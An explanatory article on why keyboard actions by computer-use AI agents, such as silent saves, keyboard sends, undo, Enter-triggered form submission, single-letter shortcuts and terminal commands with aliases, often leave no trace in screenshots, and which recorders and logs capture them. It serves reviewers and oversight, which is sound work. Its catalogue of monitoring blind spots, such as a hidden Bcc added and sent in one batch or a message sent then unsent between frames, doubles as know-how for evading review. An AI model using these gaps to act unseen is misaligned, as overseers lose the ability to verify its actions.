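# Keyboard shortcuts and typed text that leave no visible trace in screen captures of computer-use agents

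## What a screenshot records when an agent uses the keyboard

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by clicking, scrolling and typing, as a person would, and follows the results through screenshots. These screenshots often also serve as a record of what the agent did. The record has gaps where the agent used the keyboard, because many keystrokes change a file, the clipboard or a setting without changing what the screen shows.

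### The agent loop

The model in a computer-use agent takes in text and images and produces text. It has no direct connection to the computer, so a second program, the harness, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference page for developers, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model outputs one or more action calls, which are structured requests such as "click at this point" or "press ctrl+s". The harness performs them in order and returns a result for each, and the model then either outputs more calls or finishes with a written answer. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes nearly the same cycle and likens the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

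Anthropic gives an example in which the model returns three calls together: a left click at (640, 60), the text "pictures of cats" to type, and a request for a screenshot. Several unseen steps take place between the second call and the third. The harness turns the typing request into input events, which are key-down, key-up or text-insertion events that it delivers to an operating system, browser or application. (A single call for ctrl+s typically becomes four events, two for pressing the keys and two for releasing them.) The system passes those events to whatever has keyboard focus, meaning the element or window that receives the next keystroke. The application that owns that element then responds, and the change it makes, visible or not, is the keystroke's effect. Finally, the application redraws its window if anything on display depends on what changed.

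The screenshot call captures the outcome as a frame, a single image of the screen taken either on its own or as part of a recording. The screen may exist only in memory. The environment Anthropic describes, for example, uses a virtual display with no monitor attached and no physical keyboard.

Not every action call produces a screenshot. In Anthropic's scheme, the harness must return an image only when the model requests a screenshot or a zoomed view. It can answer a keystroke with just "OK", which confirms that it ran the call but doesn't show how the application responded. In OpenAI's scheme, the harness runs every action in the list the model returned and then captures the screen, so one screenshot may cover several keystrokes.

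OpenAI lists "type" and "keypress" as separate keyboard actions. The split corresponds roughly to text entry, which inserts printable characters, and key commands, which use special keys or combinations such as Delete, Enter or Ctrl+Z to trigger an operation. Typed text normally appears on the screen. Because a key command has no text of its own to display, a reviewer can see it only through any visible effect it has.

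### What "no visible trace" means

A small piece of notation makes this more precise. It comes from Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of whether models can work out what happened between desktop screenshots. They write the state of a desktop at a given moment as

*s* = (*v*, *h*, *p*, *r*, *c*)

Here *v* is the visible interface. The hidden application state *h* includes keyboard focus, the current selection, the clipboard and edits that an application holds in memory without having written them to disk. The files and saved documents make up *p*, and *r* is the condition of the running processes, for instance whether a program has hung. The last term, *c*, is the context of the task, including any corrections and safety constraints. A screenshot *o* is then a rendering of the state:

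*o* = *R*(*s*)

*R* loses information, so different states can produce the same picture or almost the same one. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a saved and an unsaved file, whose windows may differ by one character in the title bar.

Suppose a keystroke takes the computer from state *s* to a different state *s′*. The keystroke leaves no visible trace if the screenshots *R*(*s*) and *R*(*s′*) are identical, or so similar that a reviewer would not notice the difference. A reviewer may still find a small difference, such as one changed character, by looking more carefully or using a higher resolution, but even a better vision model cannot find a difference between identical images.

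A reviewer can therefore infer little from two identical frames. They would look the same whether the agent pressed nothing, pressed a key that the application ignored, or overwrote a file. Software that compares frames pixel by pixel does not solve this problem, since it misses the overwritten file and may well flag a blinking text cursor, which Pillai and colleagues cite as a visible change of no operational importance.

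Screenshots can also miss visible changes because of timing. An application may redraw late, something else may cover the relevant part of the window, and in most agent setups there is at least one uncaptured state between screenshots. For example, a "file saved" notice that appears for a second and fades may not be in any of the screenshots. More frequent capture would record the notice, but it would not reveal a save that never changed the display.

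### Three cases to keep apart

**Silent change.** The agent presses Ctrl+S in an editor that does not mark unsaved work. This changes *p*, because the file on disk is different, and *h*, because the editor no longer holds unsaved edits, but the visible interface *v* stays the same. Pillai and colleagues mention "a save operation that alters no visible pixels" among the things that make desktop work hard to follow. Nothing in the frames suggests to a reviewer that a key was pressed.

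Two consecutive screenshots can be consistent with more than one keystroke. If a selected chart is on a slide in one frame and gone in the next, the agent could have pressed Delete, Backspace or Ctrl+X in a typical presentation program. The difference may matter, because Ctrl+X also puts the chart on the clipboard, replacing whatever was there, and the screenshots don't show this. Pillai and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they built their benchmark, and their human reviewers discarded any pair of frames that did not support a single defensible action. Their scores for inferring actions from images therefore cover only the pairs that did.

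A masked field displays dots, asterisks or nothing at all in place of the characters typed into it. If an agent fills in a password and the field shows eight dots, the reviewer can tell that the agent typed something, where, and usually how many characters it entered, but any other eight-character string would have looked the same. The application hides the characters on purpose, so more frequent or sharper screenshots would not reveal them. Desktop-Delta Bench does not measure this case because it excluded or redacted credentials.

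A single login can involve all of these. The agent copies a username from a document with Ctrl+C, which in most programs changes only the clipboard. It types a password into a masked field. Then the page changes to an account overview, and the screenshots do not show whether the agent pressed Enter or clicked the "Sign in" button.

The reviewer lacks different information in each case. After a silent change, the screenshots don't show that anything happened. After an ambiguous change, the reviewer can see that something happened but can't be sure which key the agent pressed. A masked field hides the typed text, and there may be good reasons for nobody to keep a copy of it.

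### Why a click is easier to see than a keystroke

A click has a location on the screen. In Anthropic's three-call example, the click includes a pair of coordinates, so a reviewer can look at the previous frame to see what was at that point. Even without the coordinates, the pointer may appear in the frame if the capture tool includes it, and buttons and links often change colour beneath it. The harness can also get the pointer's location as text through a call Anthropic provides.

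The typing call in the same example contains the text "pictures of cats" but no location. According to Anthropic's page, the text goes into whatever the preceding click focused. If the click landed on a search box, the agent has begun a search, but if it landed a few pixels away, the text may have gone into a document or nowhere. In Pillai and colleagues' notation, keyboard focus belongs to *h*, the hidden part of the state. Applications usually indicate focus with a blinking text cursor or an outline around the active field, but these signs are small, and a blinking cursor is invisible for part of every cycle, so a screenshot can easily miss them.

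Some actions combine the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI lets a mouse action include a list of keys to hold down, so the model can Ctrl+click a link to open it in a new tab or Shift+click to extend a selection. A screenshot may show the pointer on the link and a new tab beside the old one, but it doesn't show the held key. Nor can a reader infer the key from the new tab, because some links open in a new tab when clicked normally.

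Mouse clicks and keyboard shortcuts differ in degree in how much evidence they leave in a screenshot. Clicking a toolbar's Save button can produce as little visible change as pressing Ctrl+S, but the pointer has to move to the button first, and a screenshot taken at the right moment may show it there.

### The same problem among human colleagues

Researchers in the 1990s encountered the same difficulty with people using groupware, programs that let several people at separate computers work in one shared document or drawing at the same time. In *Design for Individuals, Design for Groups*, Gutwin and Greenberg (1998) asked how group members keep track of one another's actions and why this is much harder on a screen than around a table.

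They argue that people around a table have two sources of information. One is consequential communication, a term they take from Segal's work on flight crews for the information that a person's movements at work unintentionally give others. The other is feedthrough, a term from Dix and colleagues for the information people get from changes in an object as someone manipulates it. They give the example of a pilot reaching over to lower an aircraft's landing-gear lever. If the other pilot sees the arm move, that is consequential communication. A pilot who missed the arm can still see or hear the lever move, which is feedthrough.

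Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, report some evidence that people rely heavily on such cues. In Segal's study, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. At the Calgary air traffic control centre, Gutwin and Greenberg saw a controller rely on feedthrough alone. The departures controller could not follow everything the arrivals controller did, but could see an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and infer what the arrivals controller had done.

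Software designers decide how much onlookers can see of a user's movements and of the objects the user acts on. Dragging a file into another folder shows both, because onlookers can watch the pointer and the file move together. In *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg contrast this direct manipulation with symbolic manipulation, in which the user issues a command through a menu, button, toolbar or keyboard shortcut. They say symbolic techniques produce "almost no consequential communication". Keyboard shortcuts show the least, because groupware can relay a highlighted menu item or a pressed button to other screens, but a keypress has no such visible sign. When someone selects an object and presses Delete, the object disappears almost at once, with little warning to colleagues. Gutwin and Greenberg compare this with a person picking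 an object up off a table and taking it away, which gives onlookers far more to see and more time to take it in.

This is a design argument based on systems the two had built and groups they had watched. They did not run an experiment to count how often colleagues missed a shortcut, so the argument does not support a failure rate. The reasoning applies fairly well to agents, though the agent's reviewer is worse off than the colleague in 1998. The reviewer has no arm to watch and usually works from still images after the task is over. Apart from the pointer, the reviewer has only feedthrough, which in a frame is the part of a change that *R* lets through. A silent change produces no feedthrough, several keys can produce the same feedthrough when a change is ambiguous, and a masked field reduces it to a row of dots.

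Gutwin and Greenberg added the missing signal artificially. In one of their programs, when a user deleted an object with the keyboard, a text label appeared briefly on the other users' screens before the object vanished. In another, the object swelled and then faded away. They built these indicators for colleagues who were watching live. Someone who has only an agent's screenshots can see such a label only if it is still on the screen when the harness captures the next frame.

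## Shortcuts and control keys that act without an on-screen cue

Unlike Gutwin and Greenberg's groupware, most programs do not label keyboard commands for onlookers. Some show a brief notice or change a mark in the title bar, and others show nothing. A reviewer may therefore learn more or less from the next frame, depending on the key and the program that received it.

### Saving

If a document already has a file name, Ctrl+S overwrites the older version of the file, and at most a small mark disappears from the title bar or tab. If it has no file name yet, most programs open a dialog, which is visible in the next frame.

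A screenshot taken after a save does not show the file itself, so a reviewer cannot see what the older version contained, or which folder the file is in if the title bar gives only its name. The save may also have failed. Pillai and colleagues list an incomplete save among the reasons a screenshot may not reflect the action before it. An error message might appear, but the harness may already have captured the screenshot by then.

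Silent saves matter most when the agent should not have saved. Suppose a user asks an agent to try a different discount in a spreadsheet and report the new total. The agent changes the cell, presses Ctrl+S, reads the total and restores the old discount without saving again. The last frame shows the old discount, but the file on disk contains the new one. The only sign of this a reviewer could see is an unsaved-changes mark, if the program displays one.

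### Sending

In Gmail, Ctrl+Enter (⌘+Enter on a Mac) sends the open draft, according to Google's list of shortcuts. The compose window closes, and the next frame shows the inbox or whatever was behind it. The recipients and final text are missing unless an earlier frame captured them, and that frame may be out of date. Google also lists Ctrl+Shift+B for adding Bcc recipients. An agent could add a hidden recipient and send the message in one batch, a set of action calls that the model returns together and the harness runs in order.

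Chat programs vary more. Slack's *Set your Enter key preference* describes a setting for whether Enter sends a message or starts a new line. Shift+Enter starts a new line in the first case, and Ctrl+Enter sends the message in the second. In Zulip, another team chat program, Enter starts a new line and Ctrl+Enter sends by default, but users can change this by following Zulip's *Configure send message keys*.

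A chat message normally appears in the conversation once the agent sends it, so the next frame shows the text but not the key that sent it. The setting that controls whether Enter sends the message or starts a new line is rarely on screen either. If an agent types two paragraphs with an Enter between them, it may post the first paragraph on its own in one user's Slack and leave both paragraphs as an unsent draft in another's.

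Slack also has a shortcut, Ctrl+Z, that it lists as "Unsend a message". If the agent presses Enter and then Ctrl+Z before the next screenshot, the screenshot may show no sign of the message, though a colleague could have read it in between.

### Delete, Undo and Redo

Delete acts on the current selection, or at the text cursor if nothing is selected. In a document it removes the next character, and in a file manager it usually moves the selected file to the trash. In Slack it deletes a message that the user sent, if that message has focus. If the object was in view before, the next frame shows that it is gone but not where it went. On Windows, Delete moves a file to the Recycle Bin and Shift+Delete normally bypasses the bin, but the folder window looks the same after either.

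A deletion can also extend beyond the visible area. In Gmail, typing * and then a selects all conversations, and # deletes the selection, but the frames show only the rows that fit in the window.

Undo is harder to follow because it makes the screen look as it did earlier. Programs commonly keep a list of recent edits. Ctrl+Z reverses the latest one and moves it to a second list, from which Redo (usually Ctrl+Y or Ctrl+Shift+Z) can apply it again. After an edit and an undo, the document looks as it did before the edit, but the redo list has a new entry. If the agent then types something else, most programs empty the redo list, and the undone edit can no longer be redone.

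Shortcuts that act on whole messages can also leave no visible trace. In Gmail's message list, e archives a conversation and z undoes the last action. If an agent presses e and then z between two screenshots, the inbox looks the same in both.

### Tab, then Enter or Space

Tab moves keyboard focus to the next control. Space then typically presses a button or ticks a checkbox, and Enter presses a button or follows a link. The result is normally the same as a click's, but the pointer stays where it was, perhaps over an unrelated control. A frame taken between the two keystrokes may show an outline around the focused control. If the harness runs both keystrokes in one batch, no such frame exists.

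According to Google, pressing ? in Gmail opens the list of shortcuts, and pressing Tab once moves to a link named "Enable" or "Disable". If the link is "Enable", pressing Enter turns on Gmail's optional shortcuts. After the agent closes the list, the inbox looks the same as before, but letter keys that previously did nothing now archive and mute conversations.

The number of Tab presses also matters. Each press moves focus one step along an order that the page's author chose, and a frame does not show that order. In many mail programs, Tab moves focus from the message body to the Send button, so pressing Tab and then Enter sends the message. With one more Tab, Enter might open the formatting options or discard the draft.

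### Enter inside a form field

When an agent presses Enter in a single-line field on a web page, it often activates a button that never had keyboard focus. The HTML standard, which a group called WHATWG maintains, uses the term "implicit submission" for this. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure* sets out the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

1. The browser finds the form's default button. This is the first submit button in "tree order", the order in which elements occur in the page's structure.
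2. If the default button is not disabled, the browser fires a click event at it, much as if the user had clicked it.
3. If the form has no submit button, the browser counts the fields that block implicit submission. These are the single-line fields for text, searches, telephone numbers, web addresses, email addresses, passwords, numbers, dates and times. If there is more than one, nothing happens. Otherwise the browser submits the form directly.
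4. Before sending anything, the browser normally checks that the fields contain valid values. The page's own code can also cancel the submission.

A search form with one text field and no button therefore submits on Enter, but a login form with a username field, a password field and no submit button does not, unless the page's code handles the key. Browsers may not always follow this rule. In a bug report still marked "unconfirmed", *Blocking of implicit form submission ignores type="date" and type="time"*, Dewachter wrote that Firefox 99 submitted a form with a date field, a text field and no button, although the standard counts both fields as blocking.

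A reviewer cannot always tell from a button's appearance what Enter will do. In an example from HTMLHell's *Submit to the Quirks of HTML* (2024), changing the button's type from "submit" to "button" stops Enter from submitting the form, even though the two types may look the same. Disabling the submit button has the same effect.

The default button may also be an unexpected one. In 2005 Kornel Lesinski complained about the standard's choice of the first button in a form, which he said is often something like "remove this element". On PayPal's login page at the time, he wrote, the first button created a new account. Hickson (2005), in *The first submit button in a form is the form's default button*, agreed but replied that browsers already worked this way. A later post on the forum of WICG, a group that discusses proposals for web features, describes a form with "Previous" and "Next" buttons,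 where Enter takes the user back a page if "Previous" comes first in the page's structure. A reviewer who sees the earlier page return could easily conclude that the agent clicked "Previous".

Enter can activate a button that appears in none of the frames. Web pages can move and hide elements with CSS, a styling language. In WHATWG's *HTMLForms*, a 2012 mailing-list thread, Hickson wrote that he had changed the standard to make clear that browsers must ignore CSS when they determine the default button.

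The next frame often shows a new page, and its address may include what the form sent. In an example from WHATWG, a user types "cats" and "fur" into a form's two fields. If the form uses the GET method, the browser loads an address ending in "/find.cgi?t=cats&q=fur", and a reviewer can read both values if the address bar shows the full address. If the form uses POST, the browser sends the values in the body of the request instead of the address.

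The reviewer can't tell in either case whether the agent pressed Enter or clicked the default button. The browser's events may also fail to show which it was. As hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* explains, pressing Enter produces a click event on the submit button before the form's submit event. The submit event identifies the same button whichever the agent did. A script that counts clicks on the page would record one for Enter, even though the agent never used the mouse.

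### Single-letter shortcuts

Some programs assign commands to ordinary letters, so text typed while keyboard focus is outside a text field can act as a series of commands. Accessibility specialists have written about this problem because it affects people who control a computer by voice.

Success criterion 2.1.4 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), covers shortcuts that consist only of letters, punctuation, numbers or symbols, including sequences such as G followed by A. A website that has such shortcuts must let users turn them off, let users add a key such as Ctrl or Alt to them, or keep them inactive unless the relevant component has focus. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)*, the purpose is to reduce accidental activation.

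An earlier edition of the same guidance, W3C's *Understanding Success Criterion 2.1.4*, gives an example from a web mail program. Keyboard focus is on the main window when a visitor walks in and says "Hey Kim", and the user's microphone picks it up. The "y" archives the current message, the "k" moves to another conversation and the "m" mutes a conversation. If focus had been in a text field, the words would have appeared there as stray text, which W3C describes as "easily seen and undone".

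Whether an agent faces this risk depends on how its harness enters text. According to W3C's current page, most speech software inserts dictated text directly into a field instead of simulating key presses. Some programs do simulate key presses, which puts their users at risk. A harness can likewise trigger shortcuts if it types "Hey Kim" as separate key presses, but generally not if it inserts the whole string into a field. With either method, the action call may contain only the text.

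Gmail can treat a word typed outside a text field partly as commands and partly as text. Suppose an agent tries to type "Thanks" as a reply while a conversation is open, shortcuts are on and focus is outside any text field. In Google's current list of shortcuts, Shift+t adds the conversation to Tasks, h has no function, and a starts a reply to everyone. If the reply field opens quickly enough, the last three letters go into it. Otherwise, n moves to the next message, k goes to a newer conversation and s adds a star.

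The next frame might show a reply containing "nks", which looks like a typing error. A reviewer would have no particular reason to open the task list, or to notice that the reply is now addressed to everyone. If the word had contained an e before any letter that opens a text field, the agent would have archived the conversation.

### One key, several meanings

Even if a reviewer knew which key the agent had pressed, they would still need to know where the keystroke went. The examples in the table come from shortcut lists by Google, Slack and Microsoft. Microsoft's list covers a mail app.

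| Key | One meaning | Another meaning | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+A | Archives, in the mail app's message list | Selects all, inside a message | Focus |
| Ctrl+Z | Unsends a message in Slack | Undoes the last edit in a Slack canvas (a shared document) | Focus |
| Shift+Esc | Moves focus to Gmail's main window | Marks all messages as read in Slack | Application |
| Ctrl+Shift+C | Adds Cc recipients in Gmail | Formats selected text as code in Slack | Application |
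| M | Mutes a conversation in Gmail | Creates a reminder about a message in Slack | Application |
| Ctrl+1 | Opens the Home view in Slack on a Mac | Switches to the first workspace in Slack on Windows or Linux | Platform |

A key's effect can also depend on the mode of a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud to blind users. On Windows, screen readers have a browse mode in which they intercept most keys and use them as their own commands. According to W3C's page, if a button has focus in this mode, the screen reader passes only Space, Enter and a few general keys such as Tab to the web page. In focus mode, it passes all keys. The letter m could therefore be a screen-reader command at one moment and mute a conversation at the next, with no change in the mail program.

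HTMLHell notes that Android's default keyboard has a button that looks like an Enter key but submits a form only from its last text field. Gmail users can also customize their shortcuts, so Google's own list may be wrong for a particular account. A reviewer would have to know the user's settings to interpret a logged "e" keystroke.

Several keys can also produce the same visible change. If a conversation disappears from a Gmail inbox between two frames, the agent may have pressed e to archive it, # to delete it, ! to report it as spam or b to snooze it. An archived conversation stays in All Mail, but Gmail eventually erases a deleted one, and a spam report may affect how Gmail handles the sender's later messages.

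### A mail draft with three histories

Different actions can leave a draft looking untouched. Suppose an agent has typed "The invoice is attached." in a mail program that saves drafts automatically, and the harness captures a frame with the text cursor at the end of the sentence. Before the next frame, the agent does one of the following.

| What the agent does | Text in the next frame | What Undo would do next | What Redo would do next | What an autosaved draft may have contained in between |
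|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The invoice is attached." | Remove some or all of the sentence | Nothing | "The invoice is attached." |
| Types " Please hurry." and deletes it with Backspace | "The invoice is attached." | Bring back some or all of " Please hurry." | Nothing | "The invoice is attached. Please hurry." |
| Deletes "attached." with Backspace and presses Ctrl+Z until it returns | "The invoice is attached." | Remove some or all of the sentence | Delete some or all of "attached." again | "The invoice is" |

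The frames can be identical because the text and the cursor end up in the same place. Programs group keystrokes differently, so one Undo might restore a single character or the whole phrase. A program that displays the time of its last save might also reveal that something happened, but not what it was.

The middle row matters more if the agent pastes a customer's bank details by mistake and then deletes them. The frames before the paste and after the deletion would show a harmless sentence about an invoice. But a web mail program typically keeps drafts on a server, so an autosave between the two would send the details there. The program might overwrite that copy a few seconds later or keep it as an earlier version. Anyone else with access to the mailbox could have opened the draft in the meantime.

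Now suppose the agent presses Ctrl+Enter to send the email. The compose window closes and the inbox reappears. The window would also close if the agent discarded the draft, or if it closed the draft and the mail program saved it to the Drafts folder, as most do. This time the frames differ a great deal, but the reviewer still can't tell from the missing window whether the customer will receive the invoice.

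### Notices, marks and undo bars

However, mail programs usually display a notice after sending a message. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, "Message sent" appears at the bottom left, with options to undo the send or view the message. If this notice is absent from the last frame with the compose window and present in the next, a reviewer can rule out an ordinary close. The notice does not show which key the agent pressed, but a reviewer checking whether it sent the invoice seldom needs that detail.

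The notice works as evidence only if a frame catches it. Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and GCFGlobal, a free tutorial site, says that the pop-up disappears when the period ends. Suppose a recorder captures the screen every *T* seconds, regardless of what the agent does, and the notice lasts *d* seconds. The chance that at least one frame contains it is

*P* = min(1, *d*/*T*)

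If a notice stays on screen for five seconds and the recorder captures a frame every 20 seconds, the chance that a frame shows the notice is one in four. A notice that stays up for 30 seconds is certain to appear in a frame, as long as nothing covers it.

Agent screenshots do not come at random moments, which often helps. A harness that captures the screen a second after Ctrl+Enter will probably catch the notice it triggers, but will probably miss it if the batch includes a ten-second wait or a switch to another program before the capture.

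Even a frame that contains the notice can mislead. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail holds the message until the cancellation period ends, by default for five seconds. While "Message sent" is on the screen and Undo still works, the message has not left. If the agent clicks Undo just after the screenshot, the screenshot shows a confirmation for an email that nobody received. A later frame showing the draft open again would reveal this. Otherwise the reviewer has to look for the message itself, for instance in the Sent folder.

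Some editors put an asterisk or dot beside an unsaved file's name in the title bar. The mark normally stays until the next save, so a frame captured well after the edit still shows it. However, the mark is tiny and may be illegible in a shrunk or compressed recording. At full resolution, its disappearance is fair evidence that the file matches the document on screen again.

If the editor's unsaved-changes mark disappears between two frames, the agent may have pressed Ctrl+S, but an automatic save also clears the mark. Some editors also clear it when the user undoes every change since the last save, which removes the edits from the document without writing them to the file. To tell undoing from saving, a reviewer has to compare the text in the two frames as well as the mark. This comparison fails if the edits were outside the part of the document visible in the window.

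## Commands typed into a terminal

An agent's commands appear as text in a terminal window, but that text can differ from the keys the agent pressed and from the command the computer ran. Many commands also change files without printing anything.

### Echo

When an agent types into a terminal on Linux or a similar system, the terminal emulator, such as xterm, receives the input events and draws the window. The shell, often Bash, reads command lines and runs them. The terminal driver, a part of the operating system, passes characters between the emulator and the shell and can change them on the way.

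A terminal emulator normally draws a typed character only when the terminal driver sends it back. *A Brief Introduction to termios* (Made of Bugs, 2009) explains that the driver does this by default, as well as storing the character for the program. This is called echo. When the agent presses Backspace, the driver drops the last character from its buffer and sends the terminal instructions to move left, print a space over the old letter and move left again, so the next frame shows no sign of the mistake.

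In canonical mode, the default, the driver holds the line until the agent presses Enter. According to Wizard Zines' *canonical mode*, it only lets the agent delete a character, a word or the line, and the arrow keys don't work. Bash and most other interactive programs therefore switch to raw mode and do their own line editing, as *The TTY demystified* explains. Bash receives each key immediately and updates the command line, usually by printing the letter typed. If the key is the left arrow, Bash just tells the terminal to move the cursor.

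In both modes, the characters on the screen are output, not a record of keys. A program can turn echo off, as most do for a password prompt. Echo can also show characters that no program received. According to Arch Linux's *termios(3type)*, a line in canonical mode can have at most 4,096 characters, including the newline. The driver discards anything beyond that but still echoes it. If an agent pastes a line of 5,000 characters into a program that uses canonical mode, all 5,000 may appear on the screen, but the program never receives the last 905.

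The driver also intercepts some keys that have other meanings on a desktop. Ctrl+C, which copies in most programs, normally interrupts the running command. Ctrl+Z, which usually means undo, suspends it. Both usually leave a small trace, because the driver can echo them as "^C" and "^Z". Ctrl+S pauses the terminal's output until someone presses Ctrl+Q, and the driver echoes neither key. Programs that try to print during the pause have to wait, so several frames in a row can look the same while the agent keeps typing. After Ctrl+Q, the waiting keystrokes may take effect in quick succession.

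### Completion, history, editing and aliases

Tab completion lets an agent type the beginning of a name and have Bash fill in the rest. GNU's *Letting Readline Type For You* gives the order in which Bash looks for a match. It first checks for completion rules specific to the command. If there are none, it treats text that begins with "$" as a variable, "~" as a username and "@" as a hostname, and otherwise looks for a matching command. If nothing matches, it tries filenames. The result therefore depends on the machine's configuration and the files in the folder, so the same keys can produce a different line after a new file appears.

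The up arrow typically recalls the previous command, so an agent that presses Up and then Enter runs that command again. A key log contains only those two keypresses, but the full command appears on the screen and normally stays there above its output. A frame is therefore often a better record of the command than the key log when an agent uses completion or history recall.

Line editing can remove a typed command before a screen capture records it. If an agent types `rm -r reports` to delete a folder, then presses Ctrl+U to clear the line and types `ls reports` to list the folder instead, the keystrokes show that it nearly deleted the reports, but the next frame shows only the second command. The cursor's position can also mislead a reviewer. According to GNU's *Commands For Manipulating The History*, Enter accepts the line wherever the cursor is, so a cursor halfway along doesn't mean that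 Bash ignored the rest.

An alias is a word that the shell replaces with other text before it runs the command. Many users have an alias that turns `rm` into `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion. According to GNU's *Aliases*, the shell reads the replacement as if it were the original text. But the line on the screen still shows `rm`, so neither the keys nor the frames contain the `-i`.

According to Oregon State's *Alias Substitution*, the shell replaces aliases before all other command processing, including expansion, which fills in variables and wildcards. If an agent runs `rm *.tmp`, the shell replaces `*.tmp` with the name of every matching file before `rm` starts. A frame shows the pattern, but a reviewer can tell which files it matched only if an earlier frame lists them.

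### Silent success

By convention, many Unix commands print nothing when they succeed. `mv` moves or renames a file, `rm` deletes a file, and `chmod` changes who may read, write or run a file. After any of these, a frame usually shows the command line with a new prompt beneath it, but not the file itself.

Errors normally produce a message, so a missing message is some evidence that a command worked, though the strength of that evidence depends on the command. `rm -f old.txt` prints nothing whether it deleted the file or the file never existed, and `chmod 600 notes.txt` prints nothing even if the file already had those permissions. For `grep`, which searches a file for a pattern, silence usually means that it found no match. Course notes from City College of San Francisco define success for `grep` as finding the pattern at least once, and for `cp` as copying the file.

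A new prompt can appear while a command is still running. If the agent puts "&" after a command, the shell runs it in the background and prints a new prompt straight away.

When a program ends, the shell receives its exit status, a number that indicates success or failure. According to GNU's *Exit status*, zero means success for the vast majority of commands, and `mv`, `rm` and `chmod` are not among the exceptions it lists. GNU's Bash page, *Exit Status*, gives 127 as the status when the shell cannot find a command, and 128 plus the signal's number when a signal ends one. Ctrl+C sends signal 2, so the status of a command stopped this way is normally 130.

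Bash stores each command's exit status but doesn't display it unless the user has added it to the prompt. In an example from FLOSS Manuals' *Introduction to the Command Line*, someone types "hhhhhh", gets the message "command not found" and then runs `echo $?`, which prints 127. An agent can run `echo $?` to make the status visible in a screen capture, but it has to do so immediately because the next command replaces the number.

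### Output that a frame misses

When a command prints more lines than the terminal window can hold, the next frame misses the earlier ones. If the window has 24 rows and the command prints 200 lines, the frame contains only the last 23 lines and the prompt, so an error near the top will have scrolled out of view. Clearing the screen removes those 23 lines too. Full-screen programs such as the text editor Vim usually restore the earlier screen when they close, so if a whole editing session happens between two frames, the only visible trace may be the command that started it.

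A program can also overwrite its own output, as progress bars do. In an example from the documentation for asciinema, a terminal recorder, a program prints "That was ok", returns the cursor to the start of the line and prints "This is better." over it. Only the second sentence remains on the screen.

Redirection sends output somewhere other than the terminal. After `python report.py > report.txt`, the frame shows the command and a prompt, and the results are in report.txt. Programs normally print error messages through a separate channel, so these still appear unless the agent redirects that channel too.

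### A move command with Tab completion

Suppose an agent has to move the file draft-may.txt into a folder named archive. Nothing else in the current folder begins with "dr" or "ar". The archive folder already contains an older draft-may.txt, and the user has an alias that turns `mv` into `mv -b`, which backs up any file the move would overwrite.

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Keys logged | m, v, Space, d, r, Tab, a, r, Tab, Enter |
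| Line displayed | `mv draft-may.txt archive/` |
| Command the shell executed | `mv -b draft-may.txt archive/` |
| Change on disk | The older draft in archive becomes draft-may.txt~, and the new draft takes its old name |

Bash adds a space after a completed filename, so the agent doesn't type one before "ar". The displayed line identifies the file, which the keys alone don't, but it shows neither the backup option nor the older draft. `mv` prints nothing, so the frame would look the same if the archive had been empty.

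Now suppose the current folder also contains draft-june.txt. The first Tab adds only the part the two names share, so the line becomes `mv draft-`. Typing "ar" makes it `mv draft-ar`, the second Tab finds no match, and Enter runs the command. This time `mv` prints an error because the command has no destination. The key log is the same as before, so only the screen shows that the move failed.

### Terminal recorders

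A terminal recorder saves a session as text instead of images. asciinema's *How it works* describes a program that sits between the user and the shell and stores all raw terminal output, including the invisible codes that move the cursor or clear the screen. The recording therefore keeps output that scrolled away or that later lines covered, but not redirected output, which never reached the terminal. Brockmeier (2026) points out in *Asciinema* that such recordings are also searchable, an advantage over video.

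asciinema does not record keystrokes by default. Its file format, specified in *asciicast v3*, marks output with "o" and keyboard input with "i", but a recording includes "i" events only if the user turns on `--capture-input`. asciinema's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares this option to a keylogger limited to one shell. It is off by default because it also captures passwords. It does not capture what the agent types into a browser or any other window.

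`script`, an older recorder for Linux, also leaves out input by default. According to its manual page, *script(1)*, it logs input only with `--log-in` or `--log-io`. Its output log keeps backspaces, which the page lists under "Bugs" as something a naive user would not expect. This can help a reviewer, because a word that the agent typed and then erased may still be in the log.

Both programs can store the exit status of the process they started, usually the shell, but not of each command run within it. If the agent's `mv` fails and the shell later exits normally, the recorded status may be zero. Both programs can also run a single command instead of a shell, so a harness could get a status for each command by recording each one separately.

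Linux itself can also record keystrokes typed into a terminal. This auditing is off by default, but an administrator can turn it on for chosen users with the login module documented in *pam_tty_audit(8)*. The setting then applies to every process those users start. The module runs when a login session opens, so it may never run if a harness starts its virtual desktop without logging anyone in.

When the agent works on another computer through `ssh`, a program for remote logins, the local audit log includes all the keys the agent types there. But the aliases and files that determine what those keys do are on the remote machine.

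In the move example, asciinema or `script` would record the displayed line by default, and would also record the ten keys if input capture were on. The audit log would contain the keys but not the line. None of them would record the "-b" or the backup file.

### Running commands through a separate tool

Some harnesses let the model run commands without a terminal window. The harness passes the text of the action call to a shell and logs the command, its output and its exit status. Readers of the log don't have to work out what command a Tab completion or history shortcut produced. Long output doesn't scroll out of the log, although a harness may shorten it. A successful `mv` normally prints nothing, but the log still records its exit status of 0.

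| Record | Keys | Output | Exit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | No | What is in view at capture | Only if a command or the prompt prints it |
| *script(1)* and asciinema, by default | No | All terminal output | For the session |
| The same, with input capture | Yes | All terminal output | For the session |
| *pam_tty_audit(8)* | Yes, for chosen users | No | No |
| Separate shell tool | None, but the full command text | Yes, unless redirected | For each call |

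The logged text may still differ from what ran. By default, Bash doesn't expand aliases in a non-interactive shell, which a shell tool may well use. If the agent sent `mv draft-may.txt archive/` through one, the alias would have no effect, and `mv` would normally overwrite the older draft without a backup. The same command typed into a terminal window would have kept the older draft.

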